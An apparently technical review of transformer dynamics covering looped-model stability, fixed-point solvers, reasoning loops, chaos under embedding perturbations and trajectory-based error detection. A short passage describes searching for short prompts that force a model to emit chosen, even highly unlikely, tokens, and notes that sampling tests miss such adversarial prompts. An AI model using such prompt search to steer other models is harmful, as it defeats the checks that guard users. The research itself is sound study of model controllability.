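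Ouro differs from the other three models in too many ways for this comparison to show why it drifts. It has no opening or closing layers, does not re-inject its input, places its normalization steps differently and was trained with only four passes. To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights and tried each normalization scheme with and without re-injection. None of the models was stable without re-injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but not the one with Ouro's normalization, so re-injection alone probably would not have stopped Ouro from drifting.

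One of the unstable models, which used pre-normalization without re-injection, looked stable by a common measure, the change in the stream's direction between passes. The stream's length kept increasing without limit, and in later passes it was so long that each new addition barely changed its direction.

The random models also suggest why re-injection helps. A large D × D matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ has a spectral radius of about σ√D. A standard initialization of the matrix that combines x and e sets σ to √(2/(3D)), so A starts with a spectral radius of about 0.82. Without re-injection, A is the identity, so its spectral radius is 1. Nothing forces the radius to stay below 1 during training, but it was between 0.45 and 0.52 in the three converted models that Blayney and colleagues checked. They also report 0.24 for Huginn, which is harder to interpret because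 Huginn normalizes the stream itself and so doesn't follow the equation.

In their most direct test of stability, they trained small Parcae models that differed in almost nothing except A, which multiplied the state by a number ρ from 0.25 to 1. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. When they ran the models for more passes than that, the stream in the model with ρ = 1 kept growing and its perplexity rose. Perplexity stayed steady with ρ = 0.25, which damps the state, so the extra passes neither harmed nor improved that model's predictions.

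### What happens within each pass

Even after a looped model settles, its layers keep changing the residual stream. Suppose a block has two layers, the first of which halves the state while the second adds 5. The state settles at 10 at the end of each pass but is 5 between the layers, so it keeps alternating between the two values. Blayney and colleagues proved that if the block as a whole has reached a fixed point, the stream has also reached a fixed point at every layer within it, and these fixed points can all be different. In the looped Llama, the stream followed nearly the same closed path on every pass.

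The attention patterns settle too, because the same weights applied to nearly the same vectors give nearly the same pattern. Over the first eight passes, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, whose attention gradually changed in later passes, so similar attention over a few passes is not evidence of a fixed point.

Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Roughly, they first mix information between tokens, then build representations that are useful for many tasks, and finally refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that a looped model usually goes through all of these stages on every pass, rather than spreading them across its passes. They measured how evenly each layer spread its attention, how well a simple classifier could answer science questions from the layer's activations, and how accurate the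 answers were when they converted the residual stream directly into a prediction.

Within each pass, Ouro's attention closely followed the profile of ordinary Llama models, although Ouro was trained with loops from the start. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass. The looped Llama kept the stages of the model it came from. Its opening and closing layers handled the first and last stages, and its looped block repeated the middle ones. Huginn's attention didn't match that of any ordinary model in the comparison, perhaps because Huginn normalizes the stream after every sublayer.

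When a model repeats all its stages, each pass can undo some of the previous pass's work. Ouro has no closing layers, so each pass must end with a vector that can serve as a prediction. The early layers of the next pass then move the stream away from that form, so predictions read directly from the stream get worse before they improve again.

A looped model repeats a whole block of layers, so the natural time step is one full pass through the block rather than the single layer used in the differential-equation account.

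### The part of the block that A leaves out

Calculations based on A leave out R, which contains all the attention and MLP outputs. Prairie and colleagues describe dropping R as linearizing the system, but a true linearization would keep the slope of R. If the state is a single number, each pass multiplies a small disturbance near the resting state by a + r, where a is the value of A and r is the slope of R. With a = 0.48 and r = 0.6, this factor is 1.08 and disturbances grow. With a = 1.1 and r = −0.4, it is 0.7 and they fade. A spectral radius below 1 for A is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for disturbances to fade.

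It does guarantee that the state stays bounded if R is bounded, but a bounded state may never settle. Suppose A is 0.5, and R is −3 when the state is positive and 3 when it is negative. A state that starts at 2 then alternates between 2 and −2 forever.

Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, computed the full Jacobian for small models similar to Parcae. Most had random weights and only 32 numbers per token, and A multiplied the whole state by one number. For each value of A, one or two of ten models had not settled after 20,000 passes. In the models that settled, the spectral radius of the full Jacobian was below 1 but could be far above that of A, averaging 0.84 when A was 0.3. At that value, A alone implies that about 0.007 percent of a disturbance remains after eight passes, while the full Jacobian implies about 25 percent for the disturbances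 that fade most slowly. The figure of 0.3 percent for the looped Llama could be too low for the same reason.

These Jacobians were also strongly non-normal. With A at 0.3, the most amplified disturbance nearly doubled in a single pass before it eventually faded.

Buehlmaier also proved that, with a causal mask, the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian come from each position separately, because feedback inside the loop then runs only from a position back to itself. The eigenvalues therefore don't show that a disturbance to one token can still spread to later tokens and grow there for a while.

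It is unclear how these results apply to full-sized models. When A was 0.9, the gap between the spectral radius and 1 shrank by about a third each time the width doubled, and 29 percent of the widest models, with 256 numbers per token, failed to settle. When A was 0.3, the gap stayed at about 0.1. Language models are much wider and have trained weights. Three of the four that Blayney and colleagues tested settled quickly.

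Buehlmaier's training experiments suggest that a model doesn't need A to carry information from one pass to the next. The models, which used at most 32 numbers per token, had to copy a symbol to a position several tokens later. Each position could attend only to itself and the one before, so the symbol had to move along one position per pass. With a fixed number of passes, nine of ten models learned the task even with A set to zero, so R must have carried the information. When the number of passes varied during training, models with A at 0 or 0.02 failed to learn the task, while one with A at 0.5 learned it, though unevenly. A may therefore make training easier without being what carries the information.

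### Solving for the resting state

If a loop's state settles to a fixed point, a model can solve for that point instead of running the loop. For example, a loop that repeatedly replaces x with 0.5x + 5 settles at 10, which is the solution to x = 0.5x + 5. Bai, Kolter and Koltun used this idea in 2019 to build deep equilibrium models, which find the fixed point with a numerical solver and use it as the network's output.

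Such a model can learn without storing the solver's steps. Suppose the fixed point satisfies x* = f(x*, w), where w is a weight. Then

dx*/dw = f_w / (1 − f_x)

where f_w and f_x are the slopes of f with respect to w and x. Both are evaluated at the fixed point, so memory use doesn't increase with the number of steps. A standard looped model has to store every pass that its training signal travels back through.

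Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, put an ordinary transformer in front of the solver. In their Attractor Models, this transformer proposes an output vector, and a second, usually smaller module refines it until it almost stops changing. They trained models of three sizes on educational web text and compared their perplexity with that of ordinary transformers and Parcae:

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
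|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

The Attractor Models also needed 25 to 31 percent less training computation than Parcae. Re-injection mattered here too. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7 percent of tokens converged when the module received the original proposal at every step, compared with 12.4 percent when it used the proposal only as a starting point.

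Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training favours stable loops because the factor 1/(1 − f_x) becomes very large as f_x approaches 1. However, they trained the language models with an approximation that takes less compute by replacing this factor with 1, so their argument can't explain why those models were stable.

The trained language models predicted best after a single refinement step, and almost as well with none, because the first transformer had learned to output a vector close to the fixed point. Without refinement, the 140-million-parameter model still did at least as well as Parcae with eight passes. Most of the improvement therefore remains when the computation is purely feedforward, so the refinement loop helped mainly during training.

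They also trained small models on puzzles, with about 1,000 examples per task. With 27 million parameters, an Attractor Model solved 91.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 93.1 percent of a set of hard mazes, while TRM, an earlier looped puzzle solver, failed completely at that size. With 7 million parameters, TRM solved 74.7 percent of the Sudokus and 85.3 percent of the mazes, but the Attractor Model solved only 54.3 and 46.7 percent. Solving for the fixed point seems to have let the larger model learn, but it gave the smaller one no advantage.

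*Closed-Loop Transformers* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2025) defines the resting state by an energy function, somewhat as a Hopfield network does. Its Equilibrium Transformer computes a layer's output as usual, then adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the energy. The energy is low when a helper network can reconstruct recent tokens from the adjusted output, when the model's next-token prediction is confident, and when the adjusted output stays close to the original.

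The Equilibrium Transformer was tested only on parity, using models of 6 to 7 million parameters that judged at every position whether the number of 1s so far was odd. On strings of 64 to 256 bits, it was 3.28 percentage points more accurate on average than a standard transformer. The largest gain was at 192 bits, where it scored 59.9 percent and the standard transformer scored 51.9, with guessing expected to score 50. On strings of 48 bits, it was 1.5 points worse. The standard transformer did better at 256 bits than at 192, although longer strings should be harder, so part of the gain at 192 may be chance.

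Eight refinement steps gave practically the same accuracy as 32, which suggests that the vector had settled by the eighth step. But it isn't clear that settling caused the improvement, because the energy was also part of the training objective, and Jafari and Anbarjafari think this gave the model a richer signal to learn from. Running the same trained model with refinement switched off would separate the two effects, as it did for the Attractor Models.

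### Settling and reasoning

Once a state has settled, further passes can't change the answer. This fits Parcae's behaviour in use, where extra passes help up to about the number used in training and then make almost no difference. Settling can also serve as a stopping rule. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped transformer that runs until its state converges, so the number of passes depends on the input.

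A model can reach the right answer and then lose it before its state settles. Buehlmaier's copying model, trained with eight passes, was always right after eight. Its accuracy fell to 89 percent after nine passes and 42 percent after ten. From 12 passes on, it was no better than chance, even once the state had settled. Yet training had made the fixed point more stable, reducing the spectral radius from 0.84 to 0.72. The loop corrected small disturbances, but it returned to a state from which the model's output layer couldn't recover the answer.

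Researchers call this overthinking. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) treats keeping a correct answer as a separate ability from reaching it. A model also doesn't need to reach a fixed point to be accurate, since the most accurate Sudoku solvers that Tomihari and Karakida trained never did.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, studied how small looped transformers approach the fixed point. The models received a sequence of reorderings of four objects and, at each position, had to compute the combined effect of all the reorderings so far. Each pass extended the run of correct answers by a roughly constant number of positions. Models trained with one pass per position solved one position per pass, and models trained with a quarter as many passes solved four per pass.

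Extra passes let these models finish working through a sequence. On sequences of 32 reorderings, one group of models, trained with a tight limit on passes, got 38 percent of positions right after four passes, 69 percent after eight and 97 percent after 16. By 48 passes, their accuracy had fallen to 78 percent. Models allowed more passes in training kept improving until they had worked through the whole sequence.

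Measurements taken near a fixed point can't detect this kind of step-by-step work, because skipping a pass there changes nothing and every pass has the same Jacobian, whatever the model did earlier. Zhang and colleagues showed the problem with 64 looped models trained on simpler bit-string tasks. On inputs longer than those in training, some failed completely and others succeeded completely. Yet in all 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong. Settling alone would also produce the similar attention patterns that Blayney and colleagues found, so those patterns can't reveal step-by-step work either. Zhang and colleagues instead record the pass after which each position's answer stops changing.

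Knowing that a state is a fixed point also doesn't tell us what it represents or whether it is correct, since a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. We can interpret it only if we know what the update computes. We do know this for a simplified looped transformer that has normalization but no softmax or MLP. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that when this model is trained to find the leading principal component of some data, it learns the power method, a standard algorithm for the task. Each pass multiplies the state by a matrix computed from the data and rescales it to length 1. Suppose the matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. After eight passes, a state that starts halfway between the two is within a quarter of a degree of the stretched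 direction, which is both the fixed point and the correct answer.

Blayney and colleagues did not know what Huginn's update computes, so they used science-question classifiers to look for information in its state. The classifiers' accuracy rose over roughly the first ten passes and then levelled off. The state therefore gained usable information as it settled, although the classifiers don't show how the model computed it.

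## Feedback through generated text

An ordinary language model has no repeated layers, but it is part of a feedback loop whenever it generates text, because the sampling program adds each new token to the model's next input.

The key-value cache stores the keys and values that every attention head computed for earlier tokens, so the program doesn't have to recompute them. When the model processes a new token, each layer reads the entries that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move through the cache from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from higher layers to lower ones.

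Suppose layer 2 of a three-layer model works out at position 1 that "bank" means a river bank. The table shows where the model can use this result without relying on a generated token.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 2 | Source | No | No |
| Layer 1 | No | No | No |

Layer 3 computes its keys and values for position 1 from layer 2's output there, so it can still use that output at positions 2 and 3. Layers 1 and 2 can't, because they computed their keys and values for position 1 before layer 2 produced its output. The cache by itself therefore keeps information from a layer's output available at later positions, but doesn't feed it back to that layer or earlier ones.

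*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the paths through such a grid as going only up or to the right unless they pass through a token. A generated token creates a path back down because it depends on layer 3's output and enters layer 1 at the next position. This path is missing while the model processes a prompt, because the prompt already supplies the next token.

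Each generated token also feeds back little information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. With greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely token, the text so far already determines the next token, so in principle the token adds no information. But it gives the lower layers the result of a computation they couldn't have done themselves. Some experimental models feed back the final vector instead of a token, which provides more information but may leave people with nothing they can read.

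### A state that grows

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes the model and its sampling program together as a dynamical system. The state is the text so far, and each step appends one token from either the user or the model. The cache holds the same state in another form, since the text and the weights determine every key and value in it. If the program samples at random, the next state also depends on the random draw.

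Each generated token is added to the text, whereas each new voltage in the memory circuit described earlier replaces the old one. The state, which here is the text, therefore gets longer with every step and can never return to an earlier value, so it has no fixed points in the strict sense. Words like "attractor" have to refer to something that can recur, such as the last few sentences or the vector at the newest position.

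### Running out of layers

A model can look up anything in its earlier text, but some tasks require it to keep revising a result. Mozer and colleagues write such a task as

s_t = f(s_(t−1), x_t)

where s is the current situation and x is the latest piece of news. Each update needs the result of the one before, so it has to happen in a higher layer. A model that works through a long list of updates one at a time eventually reaches the top of the stack.

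In one of their examples, a user asks Google's Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100, then guesses 60, 41 and 70. The model answers "lower", "lower" and "higher", but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The example is suggestive at most, because the game has only three turns and a model could answer consistently just by rereading its own replies.

Many tasks also have a shortcut that needs fewer layers. To check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a model can compute the answer for pairs of bits in one layer, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and so on. A string of 1,024 bits then needs 10 layers instead of 1,024. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, for a broad class of such problems, the number of layers only needs to grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. The proof shows that suitable weights exist,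 but not that training finds them. A model can also track several things separately, such as the locations of two people, which keeps each chain of updates short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth available between one token and the next as the longest chain of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. For Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11,662 operations at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20. This is an upper bound because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also treats this depth as proportional to the number of layers.

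Written reasoning gets around the limit on sequential operations in a single pass because every token starts a new pass at the first layer. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of operations up to about a thousand times as long. Looping layers within a pass raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the state still moves upward with each update. However, each token can carry only a small amount of information. A number between 1 and 100 takes 6.6 bits and fits in one token, but listing what is on each square of a chessboard takes up to 237 bits, which requires at least 14 tokens.

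Writing something down doesn't ensure that the model uses it, either. The "thinking" version of Gemini 3 chose 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues also consider it wasteful to spell out inferences that people make without noticing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see an advantage in models having to write down long computations, because people then have a chance to check them.

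### Text that repeats itself

Because a model's output becomes part of its input, a pattern in that output can reinforce itself. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage over and over. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark designed to provoke this repetition. Its 700 problems are divided equally among seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations, such as computing a square root to hundreds of digits, and the other four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes.

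Some models got stuck on digits and others on whole sentences:

| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B, before fine-tuning | 21% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

Every kind of model repeated digits, but repeated sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models. These rates come from problems chosen to trigger looping and from models released in 2025 or earlier. On a set of competition maths problems, no model looped more than 10 percent of the time.

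Duan and colleagues looked inside two of the models for signs of a coming loop. They grouped sentences by their average final-layer vectors and found that the model started to cycle through the same few groups, repeating its meaning while its wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which introduce second thoughts, also became more frequent just before a loop and received more attention. Once the text began to repeat, the model gave each next token a probability close to 1, and its vectors for the same word in successive repetitions became nearly identical.

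They attribute the loop's persistence to attention, which concentrates on the very start of the text and the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are repetitive, attention to them raises the probability of another repetition. This is plausible, but the measurements would look similar even if attention didn't sustain the loop, because nearly identical text gives nearly identical vectors in any model, and attention to repeated text tends to rise as it fills the context. Pasting a repeated passage into a model that isn't looping would be a useful control.

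Whether repetition reinforces itself strongly affects whether a model escapes a loop. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking off after each repetition. It will almost certainly escape, after 10 repetitions on average. If each repetition instead halves the chance of escape, from 50 percent to 25, 12.5 and so on, the model has a 29 percent chance of never escaping. A falling chance of escape would explain why Duan and colleagues found that some models still repeated digits at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes the choice of tokens fairly random.

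However, loops may start with errors in learning rather than with reinforcement, as Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* Suppose the correct next step has a probability of 0.7 in the training data, and going back over earlier steps has 0.3. If a model can't tell the correct step from four others, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back is now the most likely option, and greedy decoding picks it every time the same situation comes up. This loop still runs through the generated text, but it doesn't require the model's confidence to grow. Pipis and colleagues regard growing confidence as a catalyst that makes an existing loop harder to leave.

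In tests on small transformers that had to find paths through a graph, this mechanism produced loops at low temperature. Evidence from full-sized models is also consistent with it. With greedy decoding on competition maths, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30 percent of its responses, compared with 4 percent for the larger model that produced its training data. OpenThinker3 also looped more on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent). Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops but left the small model's responses much longer than the large one's, so randomness helped it get out of loops but did not help it learn the right step.

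Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant link between looping and model size. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because in the one family of distilled Qwen models that both groups tested, looping rates on LoopBench fell from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 50 percent at 32 billion.

If the signs come early enough, a program could stop a loop before it starts. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to give each sentence a score x_i, which is higher when the model's state resembles a loop. They then added up the excess over the normal average r:

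S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

A single high score soon fades from the total S, but several in a row raise it. The program raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for several sentences. On eight models, it caught 64 to 76 percent of sentence loops, usually more than 40 sentences ahead, and raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of normal responses. About half of the test responses contained loops, so alarms were more likely to be correct than they would be if loops were rarer. If only 5 percent of responses contained loops, a detector that caught 75 percent of them and had a 30 percent false-alarm rate would be correct about once in every eight or nine alarms.

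### Chaos or a switch

A chaotic system stays within bounds, but tiny differences between its states grow exponentially until they are large. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added random vectors with a length of 0.0005 or less to the prompt's embeddings, used greedy decoding and compared the resulting texts and activations. They did not score the answers, so two texts that count as divergent could still reach the same conclusion.

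They measured sensitivity by fitting the exponential curve d(t) = d₀e^(λt) to the distance between two runs, where a positive λ (the Lyapunov exponent) indicates chaos. They also counted how many tokens the model generated before the two outputs first differed.

In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs quickly separated. Exponential curves fitted these jumps poorly, and Jaca and colleagues concede that they can't give a reliable overall Lyapunov exponent. They still interpret the jumps as a form of chaos found in systems with discrete states.

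A near-tie between the two leading tokens is a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well. Suppose their scores are 5.0003 and 5.0000. A disturbance that shifts the gap by 0.0004 toward the second token changes the choice, even if the disturbance hasn't grown since the start. From then on, the two runs continue from different text, and they diverge for the same reason that runs with two different prompts would.

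Varying the size of the disturbance would help separate the two explanations. If differences double with every token, a disturbance of one millionth reaches full size in 20 tokens and one of a billionth in 30, so making it a thousand times smaller delays the split by only 10 tokens. If the disturbance doesn't grow and changes the text only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, making it a thousand times smaller should make the split take about a thousand times longer to appear. Rounding limits how small a disturbance can be tested, because in 16-bit arithmetic numbers between 0.5 and 1 are accurate only to about 0.0005.

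Jaca and colleagues also followed disturbances through the layers of a single pass and got much the same results with another model, Phi-4-mini. Disturbances grew in the first few layers, levelled off and shrank again near the top. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the original disturbance, as expected from a nearly linear response, so the abrupt change comes from the choice of token.

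In one experiment, Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to the last w tokens. When w was 1, the runs never diverged, and when it was slightly larger, they diverged almost at once. At intermediate sizes they stayed identical indefinitely, and at large sizes they diverged after a delay. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward, and that the runs stay identical at intermediate sizes because the disturbed prompt moves out of the window. The prompt's influence can last longer than w tokens, because each layer can pass information w − 1 positions further. With 30 layers and a window of 10, a disturbance can reach 270 positions ahead. If the runs still match after that, no trace of the disturbance remains and they can never diverge.

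Rounding errors cause small disturbances even when nobody tampers with the embeddings. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that these errors grow as they pass through the layers, and treats this as a basic limit on reproducing a model's output across different hardware. Under either explanation of the jumps, identical prompts would give different texts on different machines.

### Prompts as control inputs

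Control theory is the study of what an outside input can make a system do. Bhargava and colleagues treat the prompt as the control input and the most recent tokens as the output. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt produces it, and the model is controllable if every output is reachable from every text. These definitions separate whether a suitable prompt exists from the harder question of how to find it.

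"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested only the next token, with greedy decoding. For each Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, the experiments searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that would make the model produce a chosen token when placed before the passage. The search succeeded for more than 97 percent of the tokens that actually followed the passages. For targets drawn uniformly from the full likelihood ranking, it succeeded for 46 percent on Falcon-7b. Both figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed prompts that work. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

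Their theorem, by contrast, gives a condition under which a prompt can't produce a desired output. Attention returns a weighted average over the prompt and the fixed text. A prompt of k tokens can't cancel the fixed text's contribution if it pulls the result in the wrong direction by more than a threshold proportional to k. But the theorem covers only a single attention layer, without an MLP or a residual connection, and assumes a limit on the length of the token vectors. The threshold also contains a factor e^α, where α depends on the query and key matrices. If α is 10, this factor is about 22,000 and the theorem rules out very little.

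*Taming AI Bots* (2023) makes a different strong assumption by defining controllability only for "meaningful sentences" and a well-trained model. This definition excludes the nonsensical prompts that a search might find.

In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) classify a prompt chosen in advance as open-loop control, which has no feedback, like a heater on a timer. A user who reads the answer and asks for a correction closes the loop. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) automated the correction. They asked models for a story with a set level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, a program reported the story's level to the model, along with whether it was too formal or too informal.

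The models often overshot the target instead of closing in on it. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models could reach every level within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Even with accurate feedback, a model can evidently miss the target if its corrections are the wrong size.

Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the model's internals. They divide the possible outcomes into N groups and sample at least

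log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

prompts (and never fewer than N). With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every group that turns up with a probability of p or more will then have appeared. For 10 groups and δ and p both at 0.05, this takes 104 samples.

The guarantee holds only for the kinds of prompts, starting texts and measurements that the tester chose. An outcome that never appears among ordinary requests may still be easy to produce with an unusual one, as Bhargava and colleagues show by searching for such prompts. Sampling can therefore support a claim about typical users but not about someone looking for exceptions. Nosrati and colleagues conclude that control with hard, verifiable guarantees remains largely unrealized, and list the stability of written reasoning as an open problem.

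## Whether these accounts predict and change particular answers

If wrong answers send the residual stream along a different path from right ones, the path should reveal errors. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tested this on nine question-answering benchmarks, mostly school science and everyday reasoning. They gave a language model a question followed by one proposed answer, recorded the stream at every layer and token, and tried to tell from its movement whether the answer was correct.

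The first tests used fixed measures: speed, changes in speed, the angle between successive steps and the total distance travelled. The rule for each measure was chosen using the correct answers, which should have made the results look better. Speed did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The measures were even less consistent on Qwen2.5 14B.

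A trained classifier did better. It is an LSTM, a small recurrent network, and it reads the displacement vectors h(l+1) − h(l) one at a time, going through all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. Damirchi and colleagues compared it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a single vector, here the last token's vector at the middle layer. They trained both on one benchmark and tested them on all nine. These are four of the eight training sets, with accuracy in percent:

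| Trained on | Probe, same benchmark | LSTM, same benchmark | Probe, other benchmarks | LSTM, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 75.3 | 82.2 | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.2 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Social IQa | 69.3 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 64.9 |

The LSTM transferred better than the probe from all eight training sets, by 1 to 12 points. On the benchmark used for training, the probe scored higher in three of eight cases. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which looks odd because the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1. Without BoolQ, the ARC-Challenge LSTM's lead over the probe on benchmarks it wasn't trained on shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

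It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from motion, because the LSTM receives every layer and token, while the probe receives one vector. When Damirchi and colleagues limited the ARC-Challenge LSTM to the middle layer, its accuracy on other benchmarks fell to 70.4 percent, the same as the probe's. When they gave it the states themselves instead of the displacements, its accuracy rose to 83.6 percent. States did about as well as displacements with a second training set and clearly worse with a third, OpenBookQA. Using many layers seems to matter more than using the differences between them.

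The displacements aren't free of position, either. Adding them up gives

h(l) = h(0) + d(0) + … + d(l−1)

where d(l) is the displacement at layer l. An LSTM could therefore reconstruct every state except for the starting vector h(0). Using displacements makes some patterns easier to learn, but it removes little information.

These classifiers also don't quite predict a model's errors. The benchmark supplies the proposed answers, so a classifier that rejects "Lyon" as the capital of France may only show that the model encodes Paris as the capital. Predicting errors would mean rejecting "Lyon" when the model itself was about to generate it. Damirchi and colleagues leave model-generated answers to future work.

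### Adding the stream's location

The meaning of a movement can depend on where it starts. For example, a step towards "yes" may be correct after a passage that supports a claim but wrong after one that contradicts it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) therefore adds two measures of location to the displacement LSTM. The first assigns the answer's last state to one of 128 regions learned from data. The second records the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle and upper layers.

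This study counts a question as correct only if the right answer outscores every wrong one. It also chooses the probe's layer on held-out data, although the chosen layers turned out to be near the middle anyway. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks, across three training sets:

| Model | One-layer probe | Motion only | Motion and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
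| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

Motion alone beat a simple probe on one model, tied with it on another and lost to it on the third. When both were trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the probe scored 69.0 percent and motion scored 62.2 percent. The full detector beat both by a wide margin on all three models.

Most of the improvement comes from the state's direction. With training on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy on Llama was 63 percent with motion alone, 74 percent with direction added, and 75 percent with the region added as well. A variant of the detector scores each reading separately. On ARC-Challenge, direction alone reached 73.2 percent, motion alone 59.4 percent and the combination 75.1 percent. On one set of factual completions, direction alone scored 69.5 percent, but the combination scored only 57.2 percent. Motion was the best single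 reading on VitaminC, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, so it carries some information of its own.

The same experiments help explain why speed is unreliable. Rescaling every displacement to length 1 removes speed and keeps direction. This lowered the motion classifier's score by 11 points when it was trained on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.1 points when it was trained on the similar ARC-Easy.

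Reading the model's internals is sometimes unnecessary. On three sets of completions in which the wrong options change a single fact, Llama's own probabilities picked the true completion more often than the full detector did, by 5 to 14 points. On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector did better, scoring 73 percent to 55 for the probabilities. The study left out TriviaQA and HaluEval because picking the shortest answer scored 89 and 96 percent on them.

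### Topics and linear modes

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* asks how the stream moves when a model processes different topics. For each of 57 exam subjects, it takes 100 questions and finds the single matrix A that best predicts each layer's state from the one before:

h(l+1) ≈ A h(l)

The eigenvectors of A are its modes, directions along which A only stretches, shrinks or rotates the state. The 50 strongest modes form the subject's "fingerprint", and the angles between two sets of modes measure how similar two fingerprints are.

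On Qwen2.5 3B, a subject's most similar fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, 72 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent by chance. Fingerprints from two separate halves of a subject's questions matched 97 percent of the time. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their nearest neighbours. This may mean that the model processes these subjects similarly, but they also share a lot of vocabulary.

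The matrix explains about 99 percent of the variance in the middle layers, but this figure overstates how well it describes the movement. By the study's formula, it corresponds to an error of 10 percent of the state's length. Guessing that a layer changes nothing would have the same error if the layer added a perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the state. Across all layers, for five of the subjects, the average error was 19.0 percent with the matrix and 24.5 percent with the guess of no change.

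We also can't tell whether the fingerprints beat a simple probe, because the study doesn't compare them with static alternatives such as a topic's average state. Motion may not matter here, because using all 100 modes instead of 50 gave the same 72 percent, and the space that all the modes span doesn't depend on which directions A stretches or rotates. If the layers changed nothing, that space would contain the 100 main directions of the states. Each fingerprint also summarizes 100 questions, so it can't explain the answer to any one of them.

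### Completing a repeated pattern

Language models are good at continuing patterns they have already seen in a text. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model will often predict B, even if A and B have nothing to do with each other. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model without MLPs does this. Take the text "A B C D A", where the last A is at position 5:

| Component | Works at | Reads | Adds to the stream |
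|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, layer 1 | Position 2 | A, at position 1 | A record that A came just before |
| Induction head, layer 2 | Position 5 | The record and B, both at position 2 | A vector that raises B's score |

The induction head's query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the first head's records, so the best match is the position just after the earlier A. The head then copies the token at that position.

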